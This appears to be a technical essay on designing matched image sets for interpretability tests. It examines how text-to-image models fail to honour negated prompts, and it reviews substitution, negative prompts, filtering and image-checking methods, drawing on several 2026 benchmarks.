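Even when matched prompts describe the same kitchen, the text-to-image model still draws two different kitchens. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies how to control text-to-image models through their internal activity, uses prompts that are almost identical. One template describes a young man in a black shirt who faces the camera against a plain background, and only the word for his expression changes, from "sobbing" through "neutral" to "laughing". Even this may not keep the rest of the picture constant, because changing a single word in a prompt can change the whole image dramatically, as Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) point out in *LANCE*.

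LANCE therefore edits an existing photograph. Its purpose is to find weaknesses in image classifiers, and it works like this:

1. A captioning model describes a test photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption. This can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of image, such as a painting instead of a photograph.
3. A filter discards the new caption if the edit affects the class the classifier is supposed to recognise. Changing "dog" to "cat" in a picture of a dog would change the correct answer. The filter also discards edits that mean nearly the same as the original words.
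4. A text-to-image model redraws the photograph to fit the new caption.
5. The classifier processes both versions, and the researchers compare its answers.

Step 4 is the hard part. A diffusion model draws a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. LANCE runs this process backwards on the photograph to find a starting point from which the model can reproduce it, then runs it forwards with the new caption. For some of the noise-removal steps, it reuses the original's attention maps, which link words in the caption to regions of the picture, so that regions unrelated to the edit change little.

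To check the result, LANCE compares the change in the image with the change in the caption. If *φ* turns an image into a CLIP vector and *ψ* does the same for text, the comparison is the cosine of the angle between two differences:

cos( *φ*(*x*′) − *φ*(*x*), *ψ*(*c*′) − *ψ*(*c*) ).

Here *x* and *c* are the original photograph and caption, and *x*′ and *c*′ are the edited ones. A value near 1 means the image changed the way the caption did.

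Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. As a control, they redrew each photograph from its unchanged caption. The classifier ResNet-50 was right on 79.9% of the originals and 79.9% of the redrawn copies, but on only 74.0% of the edited images. Redrawing alone did not change accuracy, so the drop came from the edits. In one case, the classifier recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed when the edit replaced the huskies with schnauzers.

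Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images. They gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 for whether every change was necessary and 3.7 for whether the edit had succeeded. Background edits had the lowest success rating, at 3.3. Some edits changed much more than they should have. Turning a woman into a lifeguard also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender, and turning people into athletes altered their apparent race. If a classifier's score changed after such an edit, the new occupation might not be the reason.

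Later methods restrict the edits more tightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) tests learned features in a driving model. An object detector identifies the objects in the front camera image, and a vision-language model proposes at most one edit from a fixed list. If none of the listed edits applies, the program skips the scene. The researchers then rerun the driving model with the edited image, keeping all its other inputs the same, including the car's past movement.

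*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses edited images to train vision-language models, and its instructions could also be used for contrast tests. Each edit may change only one object or one attribute. The instruction to the image editor must name what is in the picture now and what should replace it, with the same pose, size and position. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images, or 86.6%.

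Unrequested changes are still a risk. In one example from *Causal-Adapter* (2025), the word "old" was used to age a man's face, and whether the edit also added glasses depended on the caption used to reconstruct the photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues had a related problem when they tested neuron labels by deleting the labelled object from real scenes. Deleting a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's response almost to zero. But in other cases the editing model left the object in place or damaged the picture, so it was unclear whether the label or the edit was at fault.

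Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit images without using a written instruction for each change. They turn an image into a vector **z** with a trained image encoder, move it along a single learned direction **v**, and draw a new image from the result:

**z**′ = **z** + *δ***v**.

The number *δ* sets how far each edit moves. Each edit follows a single direction because a classifier may respond to several things that tend to occur together. In photographs of celebrities, for example, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup, so an edit that only aims to cross a blond-hair classifier's decision boundary can change both hair colour and gender.

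Their method can also reveal what a verbal hypothesis leaves vague. One direction that affected a classifier for freight and passenger cars was automatically labeled "tracks". The edited images showed that the direction stood for a central view down a receding track, rather than for rails anywhere in the picture. A prompt set for "tracks" with rails in arbitrary positions might have produced a weak result that nobody could explain.

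### What each design gains

Editing a fixed scene makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 from scene to scene, plus 0.05 from small differences between pictures of the same scene. With ten vases of flowers and ten other vases, all in unrelated scenes, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × (0.20² + 0.05²) / 10) ≈ 0.09.

If the researcher instead edits the contents of the vase in each of ten pictures, the differences between scenes cancel out, and the standard error falls to

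√(2 × 0.05² / 10) ≈ 0.02.

An effect of 0.10 would be hard to tell from noise in the first test and obvious in the second. The calculation assumes that the flowers have the same effect in every scene. Matched prompts should fall in between, because the two pictures in a pair share a description but show different rooms.

Varying the scenes shows how widely a result holds. One of the artificial detectors in Li and colleagues' benchmark gives its full score to a vase that either holds flowers or stands in a home. If a researcher has only one photograph, of a vase of tulips on a kitchen table, and replaces the tulips with paintbrushes, the score stays the same because the home setting is enough. The researcher would wrongly conclude that flowers don't matter, when the same edit to a photograph of the vase on a garden wall would have lowered the score.

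Editing many photographs helps only if they show different kinds of scene. If every vase in a collection stands indoors, the edited vases will too. Generated scenes don't have this limit, since the researcher can ask for a garden as easily as a kitchen.

However, the average over a varied set can hide such patterns. For this detector, flowers make no difference in the kitchen and a large difference in the garden. With equal numbers of kitchens and gardens, the gap between the high and low sets is half the garden effect, and with mostly kitchens it is close to zero. The researcher has to look at each scene separately, which is much easier when both sets contain the same scenes.

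SAIA uses both designs at different stages. During its investigation, the agent can edit a photograph, for example to recolour a suit, and see how the score changes. The self-evaluation then tests the conclusion on new scenes. This order makes sense because editing is an easy way to find a promising attribute, but a general claim about the classifier needs evidence from more than one picture.

### Prompts for neurons in the visual cortex

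Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, apply prompt-based tests to macaque monkey neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and V4, a later area. They show the images to a "digital twin" rather than to the monkeys. The twin is a neural network trained on recordings from the monkeys to predict how strongly each neuron would respond.

For each neuron, the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro receives detailed captions of the 15 photographs that produce the strongest predicted responses. It writes a hypothesis about what drives the neuron and about its *invariances*, the properties that can change without much effect on the response. In one example, the neuron responds to a dark object on a pale background, and the object's identity, its texture and the lighting make little difference.

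Gemini then writes 15 prompts that keep the features in the hypothesis and vary the properties listed as invariances. For the example neuron, these might include a black kettle on a cream tablecloth and a dark beetle on pale sand. This is close to SAIA's attribute-controlled diversity, except that the properties to vary come from the hypothesis. The pictures therefore also test whether those properties are irrelevant to the neuron. For example, if kettles excite the neuron but beetles don't, the object's identity does affect its response.

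The printed template is much more detailed than SAIA's. It requires the size and colour of the feature to match the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis gives a range of sizes, the prompt must use the smallest. It also includes a long sample description of a parrot, down to the water droplets on its feathers, to show how much detail each prompt should have.

The background colour must also follow the hypothesis, so it is part of the claim and never varies in these images. This may have caused a problem that Lad and colleagues describe for a neuron that responds to eye-like shapes. The hypothesis identified the shape correctly, but the generated images did not fully reflect that the neuron responds regardless of background colour. A template that fixes the background will tend to cause this problem whenever the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly happen to have similar backgrounds.

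Gemini writes a second set of 15 prompts to test which features suppress a neuron's activity. These prompts come from a separate hypothesis, based on the photographs with the weakest predicted responses. Many neurons in the visual cortex are active even without a preferred stimulus, and particular features can reduce this activity. Lad and colleagues test for suppression only in neurons with enough baseline activity to be suppressed (166 of 205 in V4 and 343 of 438 in V1).

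The second set is quite different from a low set in SAIA. Suppose a neuron responds to flowers and is suppressed by brick walls. SAIA would compare vases of flowers with vases of other things. Lad and colleagues' method would produce 15 pictures of flowers and 15 of brick walls, and compare each set with the neuron's predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. The two sets need not share an object or setting, so comparing them cannot show which part of the flower pictures matters. If the first hypothesis were "vase with flowers", a researcher could not tell from the brick walls that the vase is irrelevant.

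In return, the second set tests a stronger prediction. The neuron should stay near its usual level of activity for a picture that merely lacks flowers, but fall well below it for a brick wall. The prompts are also easier for the text-to-image model to draw, because each one describes something that should be in the picture instead of leaving open what replaces the flowers.

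## Why prompts that say "without" are unreliable

Text-to-image models often draw flowers when given the prompt "a vase without flowers". The low set then contains the attribute it should lack, so a correct hypothesis can fail the test.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found early on that the image generator and editor used by their interpretability agent, MAIA, sometimes ignored its instructions, and that the resulting pictures could lead the agent to a wrong answer. They told MAIA to ask the editor for replacements instead of deletions. To test whether a bow tie matters, for example, MAIA should replace it with a plain shirt, not remove it. The warning against "remove" that Li and colleagues gave SAIA comes from this instruction.

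The advice did not end the failures. MAIA's editor also handled unusual replacements poorly, such as putting a vase where a person had been. Neither group reports how often requests to leave something out fail, but two benchmarks from 2026 measure this for newer image generators.

### How often the excluded thing appears

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, introduce T2I-NSI, a benchmark of 759,869 prompt pairs. Each pair describes the same scene twice, once with a concept and once with its negation. One pair asks for an ambulance on a rural highway and then for the same highway where "there is not an ambulance". A text-to-image model draws both, and three vision models estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how clearly the ambulance is present in each picture. The benchmark takes the median of the three estimates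 and computes a sensitivity index:

index = *R*⁺ − *R*⁻.

*R*⁺ is the concept's presence in the picture from the positive prompt, and *R*⁻ is its presence in the picture from the negated prompt. A perfect generator would score 1, one whose output was unaffected by the negation would score 0, and one that produced the concept only when the prompt excluded it would score −1.

Gautam and colleagues also sort the pairs into classes, counting a concept as present at 0.7 or above and absent at 0.3 or below.

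| Image generator | Pairs | Index | Present in both pictures | Present, then partly suppressed | Present, then absent | Too weak to classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 151,970 | 0.038 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 0.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 | 13.0% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 151,970 | 0.020 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 0.03% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 | 11.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% | 62.2% |
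| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 | 7.7% | 19.0% | 2.0% | 71.4% |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 | 19.3% | 13.2% | 0% | 67.5% |

The first three generators have public weights, and the other three are commercial services. The services received different prompts, so Gautam and colleagues also ran the 1,200 service prompts through the open models. On those prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the open models averaged 0.027.

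An index of 0.03 exaggerates the failure, because the way the index is measured also lowers it. The index cannot exceed *R*⁺, which averaged only about 0.64 for the open models. If a generator draws a faint or unrecognisable ambulance when asked for one, leaving it out changes the image little, so the index is low even if the generator handles negation well.

The vision models also make concepts look weaker and more constant than they are. One of them, CLIP, gave most pictures an estimate between 0.58 and 0.63, and its average barely differed between positive and negated prompts. The object detector's average hardly moved either. Only the third model, which answers questions about a picture, registered much of a difference (0.09 to 0.16 on average). Suppose CLIP gives 0.60 to both pictures and the detector gives 0.65 to both, while the third model's estimate drops from 0.90 to 0.10 because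 the ambulance is gone. The median falls from 0.65 to 0.60, so a complete success gets an index of 0.05. (These estimates are invented.)

Human judgments are therefore more useful here. Nine people rated pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 without seeing the prompts. The negated concept was still visible in 87.3% of the pictures from negated prompts, close to the 85.3% found automatically. The raters counted 6.2% of the pairs as full successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic method. They agreed poorly with the automatic method on which class a pair belonged to, and only moderately with each other, so the class shares in the table are rough, but the finding that negated concepts usually remain visible is much better supported.

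Both methods also show that generators almost never invert a negation. People found 3 inversions in 600 pairs, and the automatic method found 5 in about 456,000. A negated prompt typically produces a picture much like the positive prompt's, with the concept intact or somewhat reduced.

The form of the negation makes some difference, and all three open models did best when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean". For FLUX.2, the index was 0.058 with opposites, 0.029 with prefixes and suffixes, as in "unlit", and 0.027 with constructions such as "no streetlights". This fits the advice given to MAIA, since "dirty" describes something the generator can draw.

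### When the object has to stay

A generator can satisfy "a vase without flowers" by leaving out the vase, but that picture would be useless in a low set. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) does not count such pictures as successes. Its 4,800 prompts concern the colour or material of everyday objects, or how two objects compare in position, distance, depth or size. For "a non-red cup" to pass, the picture must contain a cup, and the cup must not be red. Each negated prompt has a positive counterpart with the same number of objects and requirements, so a lower score on the negated prompt cannot come from having more of either. Eleven generator configurations drew four pictures per prompt, and a set of vision models checked each requirement separately.

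When a prompt had a single requirement, nine of the eleven models did worse if that requirement was negated. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model that met only about 36% of the positive requirements. A model that often fails to make a cup red when asked will also often meet the requirement "not red" by accident.

Negation reduced accuracy most for colour, from 85.0% on positive prompts to 31.3% on negated ones. The benchmark uses ten colours, and nine of them would satisfy "non-red". If the generators had ignored the phrase and drawn cups in their usual colours, they would probably have passed far more than 31.3% of the time. The word "red", even in "non-red", therefore seems to make a red cup more likely than using no colour word. Elfatairy and colleagues did not test this directly, because they had no control prompts that left the colour out.

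Accuracy on distance requirements fell only slightly when they were negated, from 45.8% to 43.2%. Accuracy was already low on the positive version, so the small drop doesn't show that the generators can follow "not far from". Accuracy on depth rose slightly, from 41.7% to 44.0%, largely because the scoring passes a negated requirement when two objects are too close in depth to tell which is in front. More than half of the passes for negated depth came about this way.

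Across the benchmark, generators failed 280,067 requirements. In 41.5% of these failures, the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden. For colour, the share was 61%. Most of the remaining failures were missing objects, too many objects, or missing attributes the prompt had asked for.

### Why the word has so little effect

Prompts that say "without" are unreliable partly because some things nearly always appear together. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a bakery without bread", for which a generator still draws bread, although excluding bread from an ordinary room is easy. The paper traces the difference to the text encoder, the part of a text-to-image model that turns the prompt into vectors. Bakeries and bread occur together so often in the training data that the vector for "bakery" already contains a good deal of "bread", which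 remains even when the word "bread" is suppressed.

Prompts that say "without" are a particular problem for controlled contrast sets, because researchers usually need to test attributes associated with the target concept. For example, they may suspect that a vase classifier relies on flowers because most photographs of vases contain them. The same association that might have led the classifier to rely on flowers also leads the image generator to draw them, so these prompts are likely to fail most often for the attributes researchers most need to test.

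The text encoder may also barely encode the negation. Many generators use CLIP as a text encoder, and Elfatairy and colleagues cite earlier research in which CLIP-family models performed near chance on captions containing negation. If "a vase with flowers" and "a vase without flowers" produce nearly the same vectors, the generator receives nearly the same input for both. The pictures in T2I-NSI are consistent with this explanation. For the open models, the similarity between the positive and negated pictures averaged 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 means identical.

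A better encoder alone does not solve the problem. When Elfatairy and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, an encoder trained to handle negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the two runs used different settings for how strictly the generator follows the prompt, but it suggests that the rest of the generator also has to learn to use a vector that means "not red".

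Ordinary captions probably give a model few chances to learn what "without" means. People caption photographs by describing what they show, so they are more likely to caption an empty vase "blue vase on a shelf" than "vase without flowers". When a caption does include the word "flowers", the photograph nearly always shows flowers. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that progress will likely require training on examples that contain negation.

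### What leftover flowers do to a test

Suppose the average response is *m*₁ to vases with flowers and *m*₀ to vases without them, so the true gap is *D* = *m*₁ − *m*₀. A share *q* of the low images still shows flowers, and a share *r* of the high images lacks them. The averages of the two sets are then

high = (1 − *r*)*m*₁ + *r m*₀

low = *q m*₁ + (1 − *q*)*m*₀

and subtracting the second from the first gives

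expected gap = (1 − *q* − *r*)*D*.

Suppose a feature responds at 0.8 to images with flowers and at 0.3 to images without them. If four of the ten images meant to have no flowers still show them, and all the images meant to have flowers are correct, the average response to the no-flower set rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The gap between the two sets shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. A researcher who requires a gap of 0.4 would then reject the hypothesis that the feature detects flowers, even though it is true.

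A *q* of 0.4 is realistic. In NegT2IBench, 69% of the pictures for a single negated colour failed. Across all the benchmark's colour failures, 61% showed the forbidden colour, and if the same share holds for a single negated colour, *q* would be about 0.42. In T2I-NSI, people found that the negated concept persisted 87% of the time, a rate that would shrink a gap of 0.5 to 0.065. The 87% covers many kinds of concept, including relations such as "not on the table", so it may not apply to flowers in a vase.

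The predictiveness score falls as well. If every vase with flowers scores above the threshold and every vase without them scores below it, the score for a true hypothesis is

1 − (*q* + *r*)/2.

At *q* = 0.4 it is 0.80 instead of 1, and at *q* = 0.87 it is about 0.57, hardly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

More images of the same kind make the measured gap more precise, but it still settles at 0.3 instead of 0.5. A researcher who only wants to know whether the gap differs from zero can compensate with a larger sample. The number of images needed grows with 1/(1 − *q* − *r*)², so at *q* = 0.4 the test needs at least 2.8 times as many. A fixed threshold for the size of the gap is still too strict, however many images are used.

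Someone who counts the errors in the pictures can correct the gap by dividing it by 1 − *q* − *r*. Here, 0.3/0.6 recovers the original 0.5. The correction assumes that leftover flowers excite the unit as much as the flowers in the high set. A single drooping stem might not, and T2I-NSI found a good deal of such partial suppression. The correction also becomes unstable when *q* is large, because dividing by a small number magnifies the noise.

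Such errors cannot reverse a gap as long as *q* + *r* stays below 1, and they cannot create one if the flowers make no difference, because *D* is then zero. But they can distort a comparison between hypotheses. Suppose one classifier relies on flowers and another relies on vases being ceramic, each with a true gap of 0.5. If *q* is 0.6 for "without flowers" and 0.1 for "not ceramic", the measured gaps are 0.20 and 0.45. The second hypothesis looks much better supported, though the only difference is how well the generator followed the prompts.

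### Naming something else instead

A substitution prompt never mentions flowers, so the word can't pull the picture in the wrong direction.

NegT2IBench gives some idea of how much substitution could help, although it does not test it directly. Positive colour prompts such as "a blue cup" passed 85.0% of the time. Since a blue cup is also a non-red cup, a researcher who needs non-red cups would get them about 85% of the time or more by naming another colour, compared with 31.3% by asking for "a non-red cup". Substitution would gain almost nothing for distance, because "near" means the same as "not far from" in this benchmark and the generators handled positive and negated distance about equally badly.

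The vase is a harder case than the cup. A cup has to have some colour, so blue replaces red. But a vase can hold both paintbrushes and flowers, and the word "vase" may still add flowers to the image, just as "bakery" adds bread. Neither benchmark measures how often this happens, so *q* for a prompt such as "a vase holding paintbrushes" is unknown. It is probably well below the figure for "without flowers", but not zero.

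The main drawback of replacing the flowers with something else, such as paintbrushes, is that the substitute can affect the score too, which is why the contents of the low-set vases are varied. Let *f* be the change in response when flowers are added to an empty vase, and *s* the change when the substitute is added. The gap between the two sets is then *f* − *s*, which equals the effect of the flowers only if *s* is zero.

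Suppose flowers have no effect on a classifier's score for a vase, but paintbrushes make the vase look like a studio jar and lower the score by 0.30. The gap is then 0 − (−0.30) = 0.30, which may be enough to accept the false hypothesis that the classifier responds to flowers. Substitution is riskier than negation in this respect, because leftover flowers only hide a real effect, while a badly chosen substitute can create a false one.

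If the low set instead contains equal numbers of vases with paintbrushes, feathers, pencils and knitting needles, and only the paintbrushes lower the score, the false gap falls from 0.30 to 0.075. The separate averages also show where it comes from:

| Contents of the vase | Flowers irrelevant, paintbrushes lower the score | Flowers raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Paintbrushes | 0.50 | 0.32 |
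| Feathers | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Pencils | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Knitting needles | 0.80 | 0.30 |

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be less clear-cut, but a low score for one substitute means something different from a low score for all of them.

All four substitutes in the table are odd things to find in a vase, so a classifier that responds to *typical* vases would give them all low scores and appear to rely on flowers. Less surprising contents, such as bare branches or dried wheat, would help show whether the classifier responds to flowers or to typical vases. But the more a substitute resembles flowers, the more likely the classifier is to treat it as flowers. A bunch of feathers, for example, already has thin stems and coloured tops. It is best to include some substitutes that resemble flowers and some that don't, and to report their scores separately.

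Replacing the flowers with another object also doesn't remove the need for images of empty vases. If a classifier gives higher scores to vases with anything in them, vases of tulips and vases of paintbrushes will score about the same. That result shows the researcher that flowers have no special effect, but only a comparison with empty vases can show that the contents matter.

"An empty vase" looks like a positive description, but it still asks for an absence. Park and colleagues report how well four generators handled prompts with different negating words. They used TIFA, a score based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about each picture, where higher is better:

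| Image generator | "without" | "empty" | "missing" | "no" | "nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

"Empty" did little better than "without" in three of the four generators, and stayed below 0.5 in all of them. The differences between words are less certain, because "nobody" can only exclude people, so its prompts must have concerned different scenes, and the prompts for the other words may have differed in difficulty too. The high scores for "no" also fit poorly with T2I-NSI, where phrases such as "no streetlights" were among the hardest for the open models. According to Elfatairy and colleagues, TIFA uses a question-answering model called mPLUG, which agreed poorly with people in their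 own study. The table is therefore a reason to distrust prompts like "an empty vase", but only weak evidence that "a vase with no flowers" would work better.

A prompt can sometimes imply emptiness by describing something visible. A vase lying on its side on a shelf, or upside down on a drying rack, is unlikely to hold flowers. These prompts also change the vase's position, so the high set would need a comparable variation, which is difficult because most flower arrangements would fall out of an upside-down vase. For empty upright vases, one of the methods below may be easier.

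### Steering the generator away from flowers

Many diffusion models accept a second text, the *negative prompt*, which lists what the picture should not contain. The main prompt might be "a vase on a kitchen table" and the negative prompt "flowers". At each noise-removal step, the model makes one prediction *ε*₊ for the main prompt and another *ε*₋ for the negative prompt. It then combines them:

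*ε* = *ε*₋ + *w*(*ε*₊ − *ε*₋).

When *w* is greater than 1, the result moves past the main prediction and away from the negative one. The encoder only has to represent the plain word "flowers", which it does well, because the subtraction handles the negation. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that this steers the image without the model interpreting any negation. The method is therefore a poor test of language understanding, but a researcher building a low set only needs images without flowers.

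The evidence for such steering is encouraging but limited. Park and colleagues tested NAG, a related method that suppresses unwanted content through the generator's attention layers. On FLUX.1, NAG raised the score for "without" from 0.25 to 0.67 and the score for "empty" from 0.45 to 0.82, but slightly lowered a score meant to reflect human preference for the pictures. They warn that such methods can distort a picture's style or remove parts of the scene along with the unwanted object.

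Such side effects can become confounds. If only the low images are generated with a negative prompt, they may differ from the high images in colour, contrast or level of detail. A sensible precaution is to give the high set a negative prompt too, naming something irrelevant to both sets, such as "bicycles". Both sets then go through the same procedure, but only the low set loses things that the model associates with flowers, such as greenery or bright colours.

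Park and colleagues' own method, DeRO, changes the text vectors before the generator uses them. For "a shoe without laces", it works as follows:

1. A language model writes several prompts that contain the unwanted attribute, such as "a sneaker with clearly tied shoelaces".
2. It writes several more for the desired result, such as "a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper".
3. The text encoder turns both groups into vectors, and the method finds the main direction of each group.
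4. It uses the two directions to correct the vector **x** of the original prompt:

**x̂** = (*I* − *P*_B)*P*_S **x** + *P*_S(*I* − *P*_B)**x**.

*P*_S keeps the part of a vector that lies along the direction for laceless shoes, and *I* − *P*_B removes the part that lies along the direction for laces. The two terms apply these operations in opposite orders. Park and colleagues say the first term secures the meaning and the second restores context and style that the first may have lost.

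DeRO raised the score for "without" from 0.17 to 0.46 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.25 to 0.67 on FLUX.1, the same as NAG. The prompts in its second step are largely substitution prompts, which describe an object by what it has, such as "a slip-on shoe" for "a shoe without laces." For a contrast set, a researcher could prompt the generator directly for a slip-on shoe and skip the vector arithmetic, though this would test a different style of shoe. DeRO is more useful when no natural substitute exists.

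### Editing and filtering

Editing a picture of a vase with flowers can produce a comparison image with either an empty vase or something else in place of the flowers. But "remove the flowers" is still a request for absence, and a replacement may have its own effect. Li and colleagues report that when the image generator does not follow a prompt, the SAIA agent usually either edits one of the classifier's highest-scoring photographs or leaves the faulty pictures out of its analysis.

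To filter out faulty pictures, the researcher generates more images than the test needs and keeps the ones without flowers. If flowers appear in 40% of the images (*q* = 0.4), getting ten usable pictures takes about 17 attempts on average. If they appear in 87%, it takes about 77.

An automatic filter has to recognise absence correctly, and the wording of its question matters. Elfatairy and colleagues compared eight vision-language models with human judgments on 600 generated pictures. They first asked about each requirement in positive form, such as "is the bench wooden?", where the correct answer for a non-wooden bench is no. They then asked about the negated requirements in negative form, such as "is the bench non-wooden?". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

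| Model | One question about the whole prompt | Separate questions, positive form | Separate questions, negative form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |

All eight models agreed less with people when the question was negative, by 1.3 to 18.8 points, with the largest drop in InternVL3.5-8B. For comparison, individual annotators had a kappa of 65.6 with the majority of the other annotators, and the benchmark's detector-based method, which doesn't use questions, reached 72.0.

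A filter for the low set should therefore test each picture with the question "does the vase hold flowers?" and keep those for which the answer is no. Checking whether the picture matches "a vase without flowers" can fail in the same way as the generator. A filter that tends to miss the negation would keep vases that hold flowers and might reject empty ones.

Filtering can also unbalance the two sets. Suppose the generator nearly always adds flowers to a vase on a dining table but often omits them when the vase is in a museum. After filtering, most of the low images show museums while the high images still show dining tables, so the setting becomes a confound. The researcher can avoid this by repeating each failed prompt until it succeeds, or by dropping both pictures of a matched pair when one fails. If the dining-table prompts never succeed, the test covers only the remaining settings.

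For most attributes, a reasonable low set would include several substitutes in matched scenes and some empty vases made by editing or with a negative prompt. All the images would be filtered with positive questions. This recommendation is based on how image generators behave rather than on a direct comparison of test results. Neither Rott Shaham and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report testing the same hypotheses with both negation-based and substitution prompts.

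Li and colleagues' artificial detectors would make such a comparison easy. One of them gives its full score only to vases with flowers, so the correct hypothesis is known. For the same scenes, a language model could write ten low prompts that say "without flowers" and ten that use substitutes, and the researcher could count the images in each set that still show flowers. If the shrinkage formula captures the main problem, the two gaps should differ by about as much as the counts predict. Any remaining difference would come largely from the substitutes. Repeating the test with a detector that relies on ceramic, under the false hypothesis that it relies on flowers, would show how often substitutes create a gap where none should exist.

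## Whether the generated images test what they are meant to test

Much higher scores for the high set than for the low set support the hypothesis only if the prompts express it, the images show what the prompts say, and the sets don't differ in something else that affects the unit. A test can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third, so each needs its own check.

| Question | How it can fail | Check |
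|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt express the hypothesis? | "A floral vase on a shelf", written for the high set, could mean a vase with painted flowers | A person or a second language model reads the prompts without knowing which set they belong to |
| Does the image show what the prompt says? | "A vase holding paintbrushes" produces a vase of roses with paintbrushes beside it | People, an object detector or a vision-language model answer questions about each image |
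| Do the sets differ in anything else? | Nine of the ten flower vases stand by a window, but only two of the others do | Someone counts background factors in both sets |

### Reading the prompts blind

A prompt can fail to test the hypothesis even if it has no obvious mistake. A language model might put "A vase in a florist's window" in the low set because it doesn't mention flowers, but almost any picture of that scene will be full of them.

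*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many machine-written prompts fail a careful reading. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 groups of three prompts for the paper's benchmark of text-to-image models. In each group, one prompt describes a scene under ordinary natural laws, and the other two describe it under an altered law, one with the visible outcome stated and one without. Five of the researchers reviewed the groups and kept those that at least two of them approved, which left 1,092 (36.4%). Most of the rejected groups had an ambiguous visual outcome or faulty reasoning from the law to the outcome. Prompts about vases are much easier to write, so far fewer should fail.

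In one form of blind reading, the researcher shuffles all 20 prompts and asks a reader whether each picture would show a vase and whether the vase would hold flowers. The researcher then rewrites any prompt for which the reader answers wrongly or says "unclear".

In the other, the reader sees the two lists labeled A and B, without the hypothesis, and describes how they differ. The right answer is "A has flowers", while an answer like "A is set in homes and B in workshops" reveals a confound before anyone generates an image. If the reader is a language model, it should preferably be a different one from the model that wrote the prompts, because the same model would probably interpret "a floral vase" the same way both times.

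### Checking what each image shows

For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues used a Gemini image model to make images that contradict expectations, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two people independently answered a multiple-choice question about each image, such as how many legs the animal has, without knowing the intended answer. An image passed only if both chose the intended answer and found no problems, such as a cropped object or a visible editing boundary. Of 936 candidates, 510 (54.5%) passed.

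Two people can check the 20 images in one contrast set in a few minutes. But a study of several hundred neurons needs thousands of images, so most researchers will want an automatic check.

*GenEval* (2023) uses an object detector to find the objects in an image and compares them with the prompt. Its results matched people's judgments on 83% of images, while pairs of people agreed on 88%. It had difficulty with overlapping objects of the same kind, so it may be less reliable for bunches of flowers and jars of pencils.

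Detectors also become outdated as image generators change. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complex prompts, includes an audit of 227 images that GenEval's original checker had rejected. GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them (83.7%) as satisfying the prompt. The audit covered only rejected images, so it does not estimate how many faulty images the checker accepted.

Vision-language models can answer a wider range of questions, but they often report what is usual instead of what is in the picture. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such models on 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair was ordinary, and the other showed an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the unusual ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their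 errors on the unusual images, the models gave the normal number for that object.

The models wrongly gave the normal number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it added them. This matters for low sets, where the checker has to notice that something is missing.

The problem varies with the attribute, however. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), every model tested was more than 80% accurate when asked the colour of "this" object, even when the colour was unnatural. An empty vase is also much less strange than a four-eared rabbit, so a checker should make fewer mistakes on it.

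If a checker is biased toward reporting flowers in vases, it will reject some images in the low set that have no flowers, which mostly wastes time. It will also accept some images in the high set that are missing their flowers, which lowers that set's average if the unit relies on flowers.

Taking the majority answer from several models may not help much, because they tend to err in the same direction. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also found that, across many models and subject areas, errors on altered images mostly followed expectations.

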